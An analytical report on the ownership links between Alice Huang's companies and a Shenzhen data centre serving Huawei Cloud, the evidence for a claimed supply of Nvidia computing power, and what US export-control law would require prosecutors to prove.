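Century Litong, the server-rental company in the financing records that Reuters examined, and Century Longteng have clearly different names in Chinese, though in English they look like two spellings of the same name. Century Longteng is 世纪珑腾, short for 上海世纪珑腾数据科技有限公司 (Shanghai Century Longteng Data Technology). Century Litong is a joint venture of Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, a manufacturer of metal and electronic parts. Lettall's Chinese short name is 利通电子 ("Litong Electronics"), as in its *关于上海证券交易所对公司2024年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2025). The "Litong" in the joint venture's name evidently comes from Lettall and shares no character with "Longteng" (珑腾).

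They are therefore separate companies, and a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other, though they may be related. Century Longteng shares the word "Century" (世纪) with its parent, Century Huatong, and a joint venture often takes half its name from each partner. Century Litong also kept servers at the Shanghai data centre that Century Huatong developed, and Lettall described the site in 2023 as part of Century Litong's rental business, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026).

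The timing also fits a partnership. In June 2023 Lettall announced that it would take a majority stake in a new company that would lease computing power to AI projects, as Tang (2023) reported in *China's Lettall Hits 2 1/2-Year High on Plan to Take Majority Stake*. Century Longteng or another part of the Century Huatong group would be an obvious candidate to hold the remaining stake.

This remains an inference until a shareholder list confirms it. It matters for Tesari's findings because Century Litong rents out servers. If Century Longteng owned part of Century Litong, Shanghai Hexi's reported 27% stake would have given Hexi an indirect interest in a supplier of computing power until 2024, separate from any link through the Shenzhen data centre or Huawei Cloud.

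## Evidence that the computing power came from Nvidia chips

Company records cannot settle which processors ran in Shenzhen, and the outlets that relayed CNBC's story disagree about whether its other evidence did.

### The documents that CNBC examined

China Money Network reports that CNBC's findings did not establish whether the data centre bought or used Nvidia chips. That seems to contradict the claim, relayed by il Giornale and Journal du Net, that companies linked to Alice Huang were tied to a supply of Nvidia computing power to Huawei around December 2023.

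These accounts may concern different companies. China Money Network's remark is only about the Shenzhen data centre. The Italian and French accounts attribute the supply to unnamed companies linked to Alice Huang, and neither says that Shenzhen Yifeng was one of them. If the supplier was another company, all three outlets could be right. The published accounts do not connect the Nvidia claim to the Shenzhen ownership chain, though readers are likely to connect them when the claim appears shortly before the chain.

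The documents may also have shown only a contract between Huawei Cloud and a data centre, and somebody may have assumed the chips were Nvidia's. In that case, China Money Network's caveat would remove most of the claim's support. None of the retellings describes the type of document, so the conflict remains unresolved until CNBC or Tesari publishes more.

Patrika News attributes the documents to Tesari and dates them to 2019, when Alice Huang was working in Hong Kong. No other retelling supports either detail. The date cannot be right for all the documents, because Huawei Cloud did not place its order until 2022. Alice Huang reportedly sold Osmanthus from Hong Kong in 2019, so Patrika News probably gave the documents the date of that sale.

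Patrika News also reports that the network was designed to hide Alice Huang's connection to Huawei. It gives no evidence of that intention, and layered shareholdings are common in Chinese investment. Century Huatong had also made Huawei's role public by disclosing the Huawei Cloud order in a stock-exchange filing almost three years before CNBC's story, though the filing did not name Alice Huang or Shanghai Hexi.

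ПРАЙМ and Sky TG24 report the stakes in items of only a few paragraphs, but neither mentions the Nvidia claim. This is a little surprising, because supplying Nvidia computing power to Huawei would be more serious news than the stakes.

### What Huawei Cloud ordered in Shenzhen

The evidence that Huawei Cloud was a customer in Shenzhen is much stronger. Century Huatong told its shareholders about the May 2022 order and agreed to guarantee some of the related debts. A listed company has no obvious reason to invent a customer and accept liability for debts related to its order.

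Huawei Cloud's share of the business is less certain. il Giornale calls it the data centre's main customer and China Money Network calls it a "key customer", while Patrika News describes it as one major customer, so there may be others. Shenzhen Yifeng's revenue by customer would show Huawei Cloud's share. Century Huatong's annual reports may not, because Chinese listed companies often withhold the names of their largest customers, and a subsidiary's biggest customer can be too small to rank among the whole group's largest.

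No public contract between Shenzhen Yifeng and Huawei Cloud is known. China Money Network writes that the centre "provided computing services" to Huawei Cloud, which literally means that Shenzhen Yifeng rented out computing power. But the outlet was summarising another newsroom's work, and a journalist might use the same phrase for any data centre.

Century Huatong's figures suggest colocation. The first phase had a construction budget of 900 million yuan, or about $127 million at the exchange rate in the financing records that Reuters examined. At $450,000 a server, the highest price in those records, the entire budget would buy about 280 AI servers and leave nothing for the building, generators or cooling. The planned loans ran for up to 12 years, which is reasonable for a building but long for AI servers, which operators usually write off in about five. Huawei Cloud also placed its order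 about six months before the release of ChatGPT set off the rush for AI chips.

These figures do not rule out Nvidia servers in Shenzhen. Shenzhen Yifeng could have leased the servers, which would have kept their cost out of the construction budget, and Huawei Cloud's needs could have changed after it placed the order. But the budget and loans fit a construction project, and a claim that Shenzhen Yifeng also supplied processors worth tens of millions of dollars needs separate evidence.

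Builders were still working on the centre's first phase in January 2023. If the centre opened after December 2023, it could not have supplied Huawei with computing power at the time CNBC reportedly gave. The building's completion certificate or first large electricity bills would show whether it was running by then.

### Other explanations

Colocation is the simplest explanation for the Shenzhen evidence. Large cloud companies often rent space in other companies' buildings for their own machines. Huawei designs servers as well as chips, so it had less reason than most customers to rent someone else's servers.

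In that case Huawei would have chosen the processors. It could have installed its own Ascend chips, which were on sale by 2023. Many of the servers may have had no AI chips, because Huawei Cloud also rents out storage and ordinary computing, and an order from early 2022 could easily have been for those services. Huawei might also have moved in Nvidia chips that it already owned, in which case the Shenzhen building would have had Nvidia computing power, but Huawei itself would have supplied it.

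A third possibility is that a linked company did rent Nvidia computing power to Huawei, but used chips it had bought lawfully. Nvidia could sell its A100 chip in China until the autumn of 2022. It then designed two weaker versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, and sold them there until the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. A Chinese operator with H800s in December 2023 could have bought them all from an authorised seller a few months earlier, though whether it could lawfully let Huawei use them is a separate question. The chip model is therefore one of the most useful details missing from the published accounts.

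The computing power could also have come from somewhere other than Shenzhen, and in that case Century Litong is the best candidate among the known companies. Reuters reports that Century Litong began in 2023 as a subsidiary of Century Longteng, and that an investment company linked to Kang Wei and to Alice Huang's sister, Huang Yu, used to hold part of Century Longteng. The manufacturer Lettall invested in Century Litong in 2023 and owned all of it by mid-2024.

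In December 2023, Century Litong was a young server-rental company with an ownership link to Alice Huang's family. It is also one of Nvidia's preferred cloud partners. It fits the description of "companies linked to Alice Huang" that supplied "Nvidia computing power" much better than Shenzhen Yifeng does.

No known report names Huawei as a customer of Century Litong, which weakens this explanation. The five leases that Reuters found, covering up to 512 servers, date from May to December 2024, which is probably too late for those machines to have been part of a supply around December 2023. Lettall's 2023 disclosure shows that Century Litong had chosen the Shanghai site for its rental business by then, but not how many servers were running or who used them. Century Litong did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

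The Shanghai financing record of 1,024 processors with 989 petaflops is a clue to the make of the chips. Nvidia's published speed for its H100 chip is 989 teraflops, or 0.989 petaflops, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Whoever completed the form probably multiplied that figure by 1,000 rather than 1,024. The same inventory system recorded more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 networking cards at the site, and common designs for H100 servers use about one such card per processor.

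However, the H800 has the same published speed as the H100. In the H800, Nvidia mainly slowed the connections between chips and a kind of high-precision arithmetic that AI seldom needs. The figure of 989 therefore suggests that Nvidia processors of the H100's generation were in Shanghai, but it does not show whether they were a model that China could import in mid-2023, and it provides no evidence about Huawei.

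The other site could have been abroad. *il Giornale* suggests that foreign data centres might have given Huawei access to American computing power without buying restricted chips. The newspaper is speculating, but the method exists. *L'azzardo cinese di Jensen Huang* (Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026), an Italian translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes how Chinese companies have got round the American limits for years and puts data-centre building sites in South-East Asia at the centre of the Nvidia affair.

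Megaspeed is based in that region and was certainly linked to Alice Huang at the time, but none of the retellings of CNBC's story names it as a supplier of computing power to Huawei. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### Records that could settle the question

Each explanation would leave different paperwork.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
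| Shenzhen Yifeng sold only colocation | A contract with prices per rack or per kilowatt | Shenzhen Yifeng's purchase orders or leases for AI servers |
| Huawei ran Ascend chips or ordinary servers in Shenzhen | Huawei's delivery notes and equipment list for the building | Serial numbers of Nvidia chips in Huawei's racks |
| The Nvidia chips were older or lawfully bought | Dated invoices from an authorised seller, with chip models and serial numbers | Shipping records that trace the same serial numbers to a buyer outside China, or to a date after sales to China had stopped |
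| A linked company rented Huawei computing power from another site | A service contract with Huawei, and usage logs from that site | A complete customer list without Huawei or a reseller acting for it |

The service contract between Shenzhen Yifeng and Huawei Cloud would be the quickest evidence to check. A colocation contract prices racks and electricity, and usually has terms about temperature and power cuts. A contract for computing power normally sets a price per server or per hour of processor time, and it has to describe the machines because the customer needs to know which chip its programs will run on.

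Serial numbers are the best evidence about hardware. Server makers put one on every machine and processor and record who bought it, so an investigator with the number can ask the maker where the machine first went. Investigators can sometimes trace a machine without entering the building. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips at a Shanghai data centre to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, after a company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack for a loan. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

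Nvidia announced the GB300's chip generation, Blackwell, only in 2024, so that rack cannot have been part of a supply around December 2023. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, attributes the installation to two Chinese companies. The case shows how precise a loan record can be, but nobody has published anything similar for the Shenzhen centre.

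Reuters found the leases it reported on in a credit registry run by China's central bank, where lenders record the equipment that secures their loans. Reporters could search the registry for Shenzhen Yifeng and its subsidiary Yixun, which might show whether either company had pledged or leased AI servers, and when. Finding no records would be weaker evidence, because a company that paid for its servers in full might have no reason to pledge them.

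An operator that rents out computing power bills from usage logs, which record which customer's account ran programs on which machine, and for how long. Unlike purchase records, such a log could show that Huawei Cloud used Nvidia processors in December 2023. If Huawei Cloud had rented the capacity on to its own clients, the operator's log might not show who the final user was, and Huawei Cloud's own logs would be needed.

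Electricity records would help less. Unusually high consumption per rack would suggest that the Shenzhen centre housed AI chips, because AI servers draw far more power than ordinary ones. But the records would hardly show whether those chips were Nvidia or Ascend, since servers using either draw a lot of power.

### Why Huawei might have wanted Nvidia chips

Apart from their speed, the main attraction of Nvidia's chips is CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia released in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for general calculation. CUDA is made only for Nvidia hardware. Most AI developers never write CUDA code themselves because they work in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to a CUDA library that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for the chip.

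Huawei's equivalent of CUDA for its Ascend chips is called CANN. A well-known AI model may move from CUDA to CANN with few changes, but a developer who has written special CUDA routines to make a model run faster has to rewrite them, check that the results still match, and find out why some parts have become slow. Somebody who needs computing power for three months may prefer to rent an Nvidia server and avoid this work, and a cloud company with no Nvidia servers would lose that customer.

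Huawei Cloud has openly offered servers with Nvidia chips for rent. Its product documentation lists machines with the V100 and T4, which came out in 2017 and 2018. Evidence that Huawei Cloud had "Nvidia computing power" would not by itself be surprising or a sign of secrecy. But the V100 and T4 are far weaker than the H100, and by late 2023 developers of large AI models wanted newer chips. If CNBC's documents concern older chips, the story is much less significant than its retellings suggest.

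Huawei's engineers may also have needed Nvidia chips for their own work. Zhou (2026) reports in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told newly hired graduates that the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. He said Huawei's strength lay in ensuring that any large AI model could run efficiently on Ascend, and that rapid technical change might weaken the advantage CUDA gives Nvidia. Engineers who adapt a model for Ascend would want to compare its results and speed with those on the Nvidia chips it was written for. A few rented servers would be enough for that, and the phrase "supply of Nvidia computing power" would cover either a few servers or several thousand.

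Guo's remarks can also support the opposite conclusion. A company that wants customers to trust Ascend has a commercial reason to run its own cloud on Ascend, and could be embarrassed if it turned out to depend on Nvidia. However, Guo was speaking in 2026, when Huawei's chips were better and more plentiful than at the time of the alleged supply.

A shortage of Ascend chips was probably the stronger motive in December 2023. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Huawei had slowed production of its Mate 60 phone to make more Ascend chips, because the same plant made processors for both and a large share of its output was faulty. Huawei's cloud business also could not use the Ascend chips that Huawei sold to other companies.

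Later estimates of output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He was defending the success of those controls at the time. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C model in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's figure. Some estimates also count dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, and a 910C contains two.

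By June 2026, Chinese companies such as Huawei were overtaking Nvidia in their home market, as ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported. Advanced chips were still scarce in China, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It describes a new Huawei system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, that links up to 8,192 Ascend chips into one machine. At that size, 600,000 chips would fill only about 73 systems. (The Atlas 950 uses a newer chip than the 910C, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.)

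Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had these motives too. They also had customers who wanted Nvidia chips in late 2023, and they had fewer chips of their own to offer instead. Unlike them, Huawei was on the Entity List, which had made it harder to buy from Nvidia directly since 2019. That could explain why Huawei would rent Nvidia computing power through another Chinese company, but it could equally explain why Huawei put so much money into Ascend and did without Nvidia's chips.

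## What US export law would require to be proved

Letting Huawei use Nvidia chips in December 2023 did not automatically breach US law. Under the main US export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an item may need a licence because of what it is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. Two restrictions are relevant to Tesari's findings. One covers advanced chips going to China, and the other covers almost anything going to Huawei. Both apply to goods, software and technology, and rented computing power does not fit easily under either.

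### Advanced chips going to China

BIS introduced the chip limits on 7 October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 (312 × 16) and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. The H800 scored 15,824 (989 × 16), but Nvidia had slowed its connections to 400 gigabytes a second, so the company could sell it in China without a licence.

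A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and kept the 2022 licence requirement for all of China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) explains. On 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to its main data-centre chips. By December 2023, therefore, anyone sending an A100, A800, H100 or H800 to China needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

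From 17 November, the 2023 rule also required a licence for advanced chips sold to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever those subsidiaries were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). (D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.) Sales to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a licence, while sales to an independent Singapore company normally did not.

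These controls apply even to chips that never enter the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips, but US rules cover many goods that foreign factories produce with American technology. The controls also apply after a chip's first sale. Sending it to another country (a re-export) or transferring it to a new user in the same country (an in-country transfer) can require a new licence.

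### Huawei's place on the Entity List

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In August 2020 it added several of Huawei's cloud companies to the list and widened the rule on foreign-made goods to cover almost any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the deal. A supplier needs a licence whenever Huawei is the buyer, the recipient or the end user.

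A chip's power hardly matters when the buyer is Huawei. The T4, released in 2018, falls far below the limits for China, but a distributor would still have needed a licence to sell one to Huawei in 2023. The Commerce Department granted some American suppliers licences to sell to Huawei, so a sale to the company does not by itself prove a violation.

In September 2025 BIS extended such restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations, then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The extension came too late to apply to a supply in 2023, and no one has reported that Huawei owned part of Shenzhen Yifeng or Century Longteng.

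### Why renting differs from shipping

A company that rents out computing power keeps the chip and sends the customer only the results of a calculation. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its export rules, and repeated that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls before November 2026 did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would have required a licence.

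Prosecutors could still argue that a rental made Huawei the chips' end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user, and applies the term to chips that a cloud provider already has. On that reading, a transfer can occur even if the chips never move. The argument would be stronger if Huawei had exclusive control of particular servers for a year than if it had bought an hour of processor time on a shared machine.

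But BIS issued that statement 17 months after the alleged supply, and described it as an update to its earlier opinions. A defendant could reasonably answer that in December 2023 the published advice was that renting out computing capacity fell outside the rules. The issue is still disputed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS's rule of November 2026 makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access.

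### How the law on remote access changed

The May 2025 statement warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew both that a cloud provider would use advanced chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same test applied to chips already in a data centre and to support from US persons. The statement did not ban renting to Chinese customers outright. It concerned only training, which means building a model from data, so it did not cover a customer who merely ran a finished model or used ordinary cloud services.

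On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access itself. At the time, BIS did not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress in late July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

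BIS then acted without the bill. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, a week after CNBC's story. The rule controls chips by their use. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

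"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million on the same measure of processing power. The H100 and H800 each score 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. The hall of 800 chips described earlier would just exceed the threshold if its operator rented all of them to Huawei Cloud. A few servers rented by Huawei's engineers for testing would be far below it.

| Transaction | December 2023 | Late November 2026 |
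|---|---|---|
| Sending H100s to a data centre in China | Needed a licence | Needs a licence |
| Sending almost any Nvidia chip to Huawei | Needed a licence | Needs a licence |
| Sending H100s to a Singapore company with no Chinese parent | Normally needed no licence | Needs a licence, unless the company or its parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Renting 800 H100s in Singapore to a Chinese company | Needed no licence, on BIS's published opinions | Needs a licence |

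The policy on direct sales to China, by contrast, has loosened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Among other conditions, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that the recipient has adequate security. Sellers still need a licence, and the change does not make earlier unlicensed shipments lawful.

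### Four possible cases

If Huawei put its own machines in the Shenzhen data centre, Shenzhen Yifeng would have supplied a room and electricity, which are not items under the export rules. If the machines held Nvidia chips, investigators would ask how Huawei had got them. Buying them before May 2019 could have been lawful. If somebody sold them to Huawei later without a licence, the seller would have committed an offence, and possibly Huawei too, for its part in the purchase.

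The landlord could be liable only if it knew of the violation. General Prohibition Ten forbids people to buy, store, use, finance or service an item if they know that someone has exported or transferred it illegally. The same provision might apply to Huawei's own Ascend chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using them risked breaking US rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to have them made and lacked the necessary licence.

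If a Chinese data centre instead rented Huawei the use of chips that it had imported before the controls, such as H800s bought in the summer of 2023, the case against it would be weak, because the import was lawful and BIS's opinions treated the rental as a service. The operator could still have committed an offence if it physically handed the servers to Huawei, which would be an in-country transfer to a listed company. It could also be liable if it had bought the chips for Huawei from the start and named itself as the end user to get them. The date of the rental agreement would therefore matter as much as the date of the import, because an agreement with Huawei that predated the purchase would suggest that the data centre was buying on Huawei's behalf.

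The case would be much stronger if the chips had reached China unlawfully. Whoever shipped them without a licence could have committed an offence, as could any buyer or middleman who knowingly helped. If the data centre's managers knew how the chips had arrived, General Prohibition Ten barred them from using the machines for Huawei or anyone else. Huawei could also be liable if it knew. Prosecutors would not need to establish that renting is an export, because the violation would have occurred when the chips were shipped.

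The last possibility is a data centre outside China. In December 2023 an independent operator in Singapore or Malaysia could normally buy H100s without a licence, and BIS's opinions allowed it to rent them to Chinese customers. China Money Network, citing the Financial Times shortly before the November 2026 rule, also said that Chinese companies could not own certain chips but could lease capacity abroad. An offence would more likely involve how the operator obtained the chips, for example if it hid a Chinese parent company from the exporter or sent some of the servers on to China. Today, the operator would need a licence if Huawei rented more than the threshold.

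### The suspected offences

Il Giornale raised suspicions of export-control violations, conspiracy and smuggling. To prove an export violation, prosecutors would have to identify the item precisely enough to show that the rules covered it, which for an Nvidia chip means identifying at least the model. They would also have to show that somebody exported, re-exported or transferred it without the required licence. The lack of a licence is usually the easiest part to prove, since BIS can search its own records.

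A criminal conviction also requires proof that the accused acted wilfully, which in practice means they knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving wilfulness, so a company may be fined for a mistake.

Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit an offence. The plan need not succeed, but under the general federal conspiracy law one member must have taken some step towards it. Prosecutors would have to show that Alice Huang joined such an agreement and knew its unlawful aim, not just that she did business with people who had that aim.

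Of the possible charges, smuggling fits the published claims least well. The federal export smuggling law applies to merchandise that someone illegally sends, or tries to send, out of the United States. Computing power is not merchandise, and servers shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to elsewhere in Asia were never in the United States. A smuggling charge would need evidence that machines had been in the country.

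Recent prosecutions have concerned hardware of that kind. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The same month, prosecutors alleged in an indictment that the owner of a California technology company had smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

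Sun's case also shows what evidence of knowledge can look like. Prosecutors allege that Sun and others used a hair dryer to replace serial-number labels the day before Commerce Department inspectors were due, and that a December 2025 recording captured this, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). People who believe a shipment is lawful have little reason to replace labels before an inspection. Nobody has published comparable evidence about Alice Huang and the Shenzhen data centre.

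The Commerce Department can act on much less. It may put a foreign company on the Entity List "even where no violation of the EAR [Export Administration Regulations] occurs", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2025 statement. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the department listed Megaspeed and six affiliates. That listing is therefore not a finding that anyone committed a crime. The investigation that Andersen called for could also end in a listing without a prosecution.

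### Why a shareholding does not show knowledge

Under the export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Investigators can infer that awareness when a person ignores known facts or deliberately avoids learning more. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard expects BIS to rely more on this part of the definition. An investor who read that a data centre was renting smuggled chips to Huawei, and then deliberately avoided asking about it, could not safely claim ignorance.

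Even so, the law would require proof that the investor had come across some warning. Owning shares in a company does not give an investor copies of its customer contracts or equipment invoices. The company can be responsible for what its employees know, but shareholders do not acquire that knowledge just by owning shares.

Prosecutors would need evidence that Alice Huang knew about the chips and about whatever made their supply unlawful. Knowing that Huawei Cloud was a customer would not be enough, because Huawei could lawfully rent space for its own machines. General Prohibition Ten covers financing, which could include Hexi's reported loan guarantee. Because the guarantee was for a construction loan, it could count only if the loan also paid for chips that Hexi knew someone had obtained illegally.

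Under US export law, exporters have to find out who owns a customer, because a sale to a company with a Chinese parent can require a licence. A share register can therefore help prove that a sale needed a licence, even if the shareholders never heard about the sale.

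## What journalists and governments found about her other companies

Most other investigations into Alice Huang's businesses concern Megaspeed, which is not in the chain of companies that Tesari traced to Huawei Cloud. Some of them had evidence about actual machines, such as import records and serial numbers, while the published accounts of Tesari's findings have none. That evidence would support the claim about Huawei if any of those machines turned out to have served it.

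### Megaspeed's purchases

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) is based on site visits in four countries, interviews with more than 30 people and Malaysian import records. The records list more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025 to Speedmatrix, a subsidiary that Megaspeed had set up in Malaysia in early 2024. The shipments were worth nearly $2 billion, half of which arrived in the first three months. Speedmatrix's address on the records was a dilapidated shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign.

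Most of the chips came from Aivres, which the data firm WireScreen identifies as a subsidiary of Inspur. The United States put Inspur, a large Chinese technology group, on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it was based in California.

The purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Nvidia said its compliance team had concluded that Megaspeed's owner was a company based outside China with no Chinese shareholders. On paper, that owner was a shell company belonging to Megaspeed's Singaporean director. A human resources manager at Megaspeed said the director never came to the office and that most of the firm's directors were based in China. The manager's account is a reason to doubt the paperwork, but the newspaper did not identify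 a Chinese owner behind the shell company.

One shipment, in June 2024, carried $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia by then needed a licence to sell the H800 in China, so the servers may have been leftover stock. If somebody later diverted them to China, their departure from Los Angeles would give prosecutors the US origin that a smuggling charge requires.

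In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia, where Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. This worried American officials because a smuggler can show boxed servers to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere. A new data centre might also have boxed servers because it has not had time to install them. Officials suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China, but people familiar with the inspection said they had no conclusive evidence.

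Megaspeed told the newspaper that it complied fully with US export rules. Nvidia said its employees had visited Megaspeed's sites several times, most recently that week, and had "found no evidence of diversion". It also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months, but did not explain why. A likely reason emerged in November 2026, when the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department disclosed in a joint statement that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, four months before it defended the company. Blocking a company under investigation is a sensible precaution and not an admission that chips were diverted, but it makes Nvidia's reassurance less convincing.

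Later reports gave larger totals. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) cited trade records that put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia-based equipment at $4.8 billion or more from June 2024 to February 2026. The longer period does not fully explain the difference, because The New York Times' records showed that shipments of advanced chips had stopped by late July 2025. Megaspeed may have imported equipment through companies other than Speedmatrix, or found other sellers after Nvidia blocked it.

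The largest figure comes from The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*, which reports that a rapport between the two, dating from at least 2023, eased the shipment of at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The headline describes these sales as "to China". The total may be higher than other estimates because it covers more companies, as the article lists Century Litong as a subject alongside Megaspeed. The list also includes Alibaba and Tencent, but not Huawei. The claim that a personal relationship made the sales possible is hard to test, because Nvidia was then selling to almost any permitted buyer that could pay.

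### Megaspeed's customers

The Financial Times has published the most specific information about who used Megaspeed's chips. People familiar with Megaspeed described Alibaba as its anchor customer and largest client. According to China Money Network, the newspaper also reviewed documents showing that Alibaba had lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in 2024. The loans may partly explain how such a young company could pay for billions of dollars' worth of chips, a question The New York Times had left open.

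The Financial Times also spoke to two investors whom Alice Huang and Kang Wei had approached in early 2025 to fund a data centre in South-East Asia. The project was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the pair told the investors that getting Nvidia processors would not be a problem. An investor familiar with the talks said the pair had cited Alibaba as a client. People raising money have reason to exaggerate, so the pitch is better evidence of what Alice Huang offered than of what she could deliver. It does show that she was still looking for computing-power business, with a Chinese cloud company as the intended customer, about a year after the alleged supply to Huawei.

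The evidence for the loans is stronger than the evidence that Alibaba was the largest customer, which comes from unnamed people. Neither finding establishes an offence, because BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export at the time.

Alibaba competes with Huawei Cloud. The Financial Times' findings, as relayed, do not mention Huawei, but Megaspeed could have served both companies. Its human resources manager told The New York Times that most of its clients were Chinese, but the newspaper did not name any of them.

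### Servers inside China

Three other investigations concerned machines in mainland China. Reuters and The New York Times relied on filings with China's central bank, while Bloomberg relied on Chinese government filings and a person familiar with a purchase.

Reuters found up to 764 AI servers and modules with a declared value of $270 million. According to i24NEWS' *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026), Century Litong leased up to 512 servers worth about $200 million, and Wuhu Century Longteng pledged 252 computing modules for a $70 million loan from Ping An Bank in April 2026. The records also list $31 million in networking equipment. Open Magazine's *Alice Huang-linked firms tied to $301 million China AI hardware trail* (2026) includes this equipment in its $301 million total, which otherwise covers the same hardware as Reuters' $270 million.

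Both figures are values that companies declared for financing. They may not represent new spending, and a refinanced server could be counted twice. The records also do not show how the machines reached China or whether US rules barred the chips.

Four of the five Century Litong leases placed the equipment at the Shanghai data centre that Century Huatong had developed. Tencent, which holds about 10% of Century Huatong, told Reuters that it had never owned or operated the project and that others had used its name without permission. It also denied any commercial relationship with Megaspeed. Nvidia and Century Huatong did not respond to Reuters.

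These records link to Alice Huang mainly through her family. Her sister, Huang Yu, owned most of Wuhu Century Longteng through investment vehicles until early 2026. In January 2023, Century Huatong held about 63% of the Century Longteng in Tesari's chain, so the two companies may not have belonged to the same group despite their similar names. Either company could have changed hands since.

The New York Times went further and identified the chips. Its reporters read hundreds of pages of the central-bank filings for the December 2026 investigation that The Straits Times republished. The filings do not mention Nvidia and describe the machines only in general terms, such as "AI high-performance servers", but they list serial numbers. The reporters looked these up on the websites of the manufacturers, Super Micro and Gigabyte, and learned which processors each machine contained.

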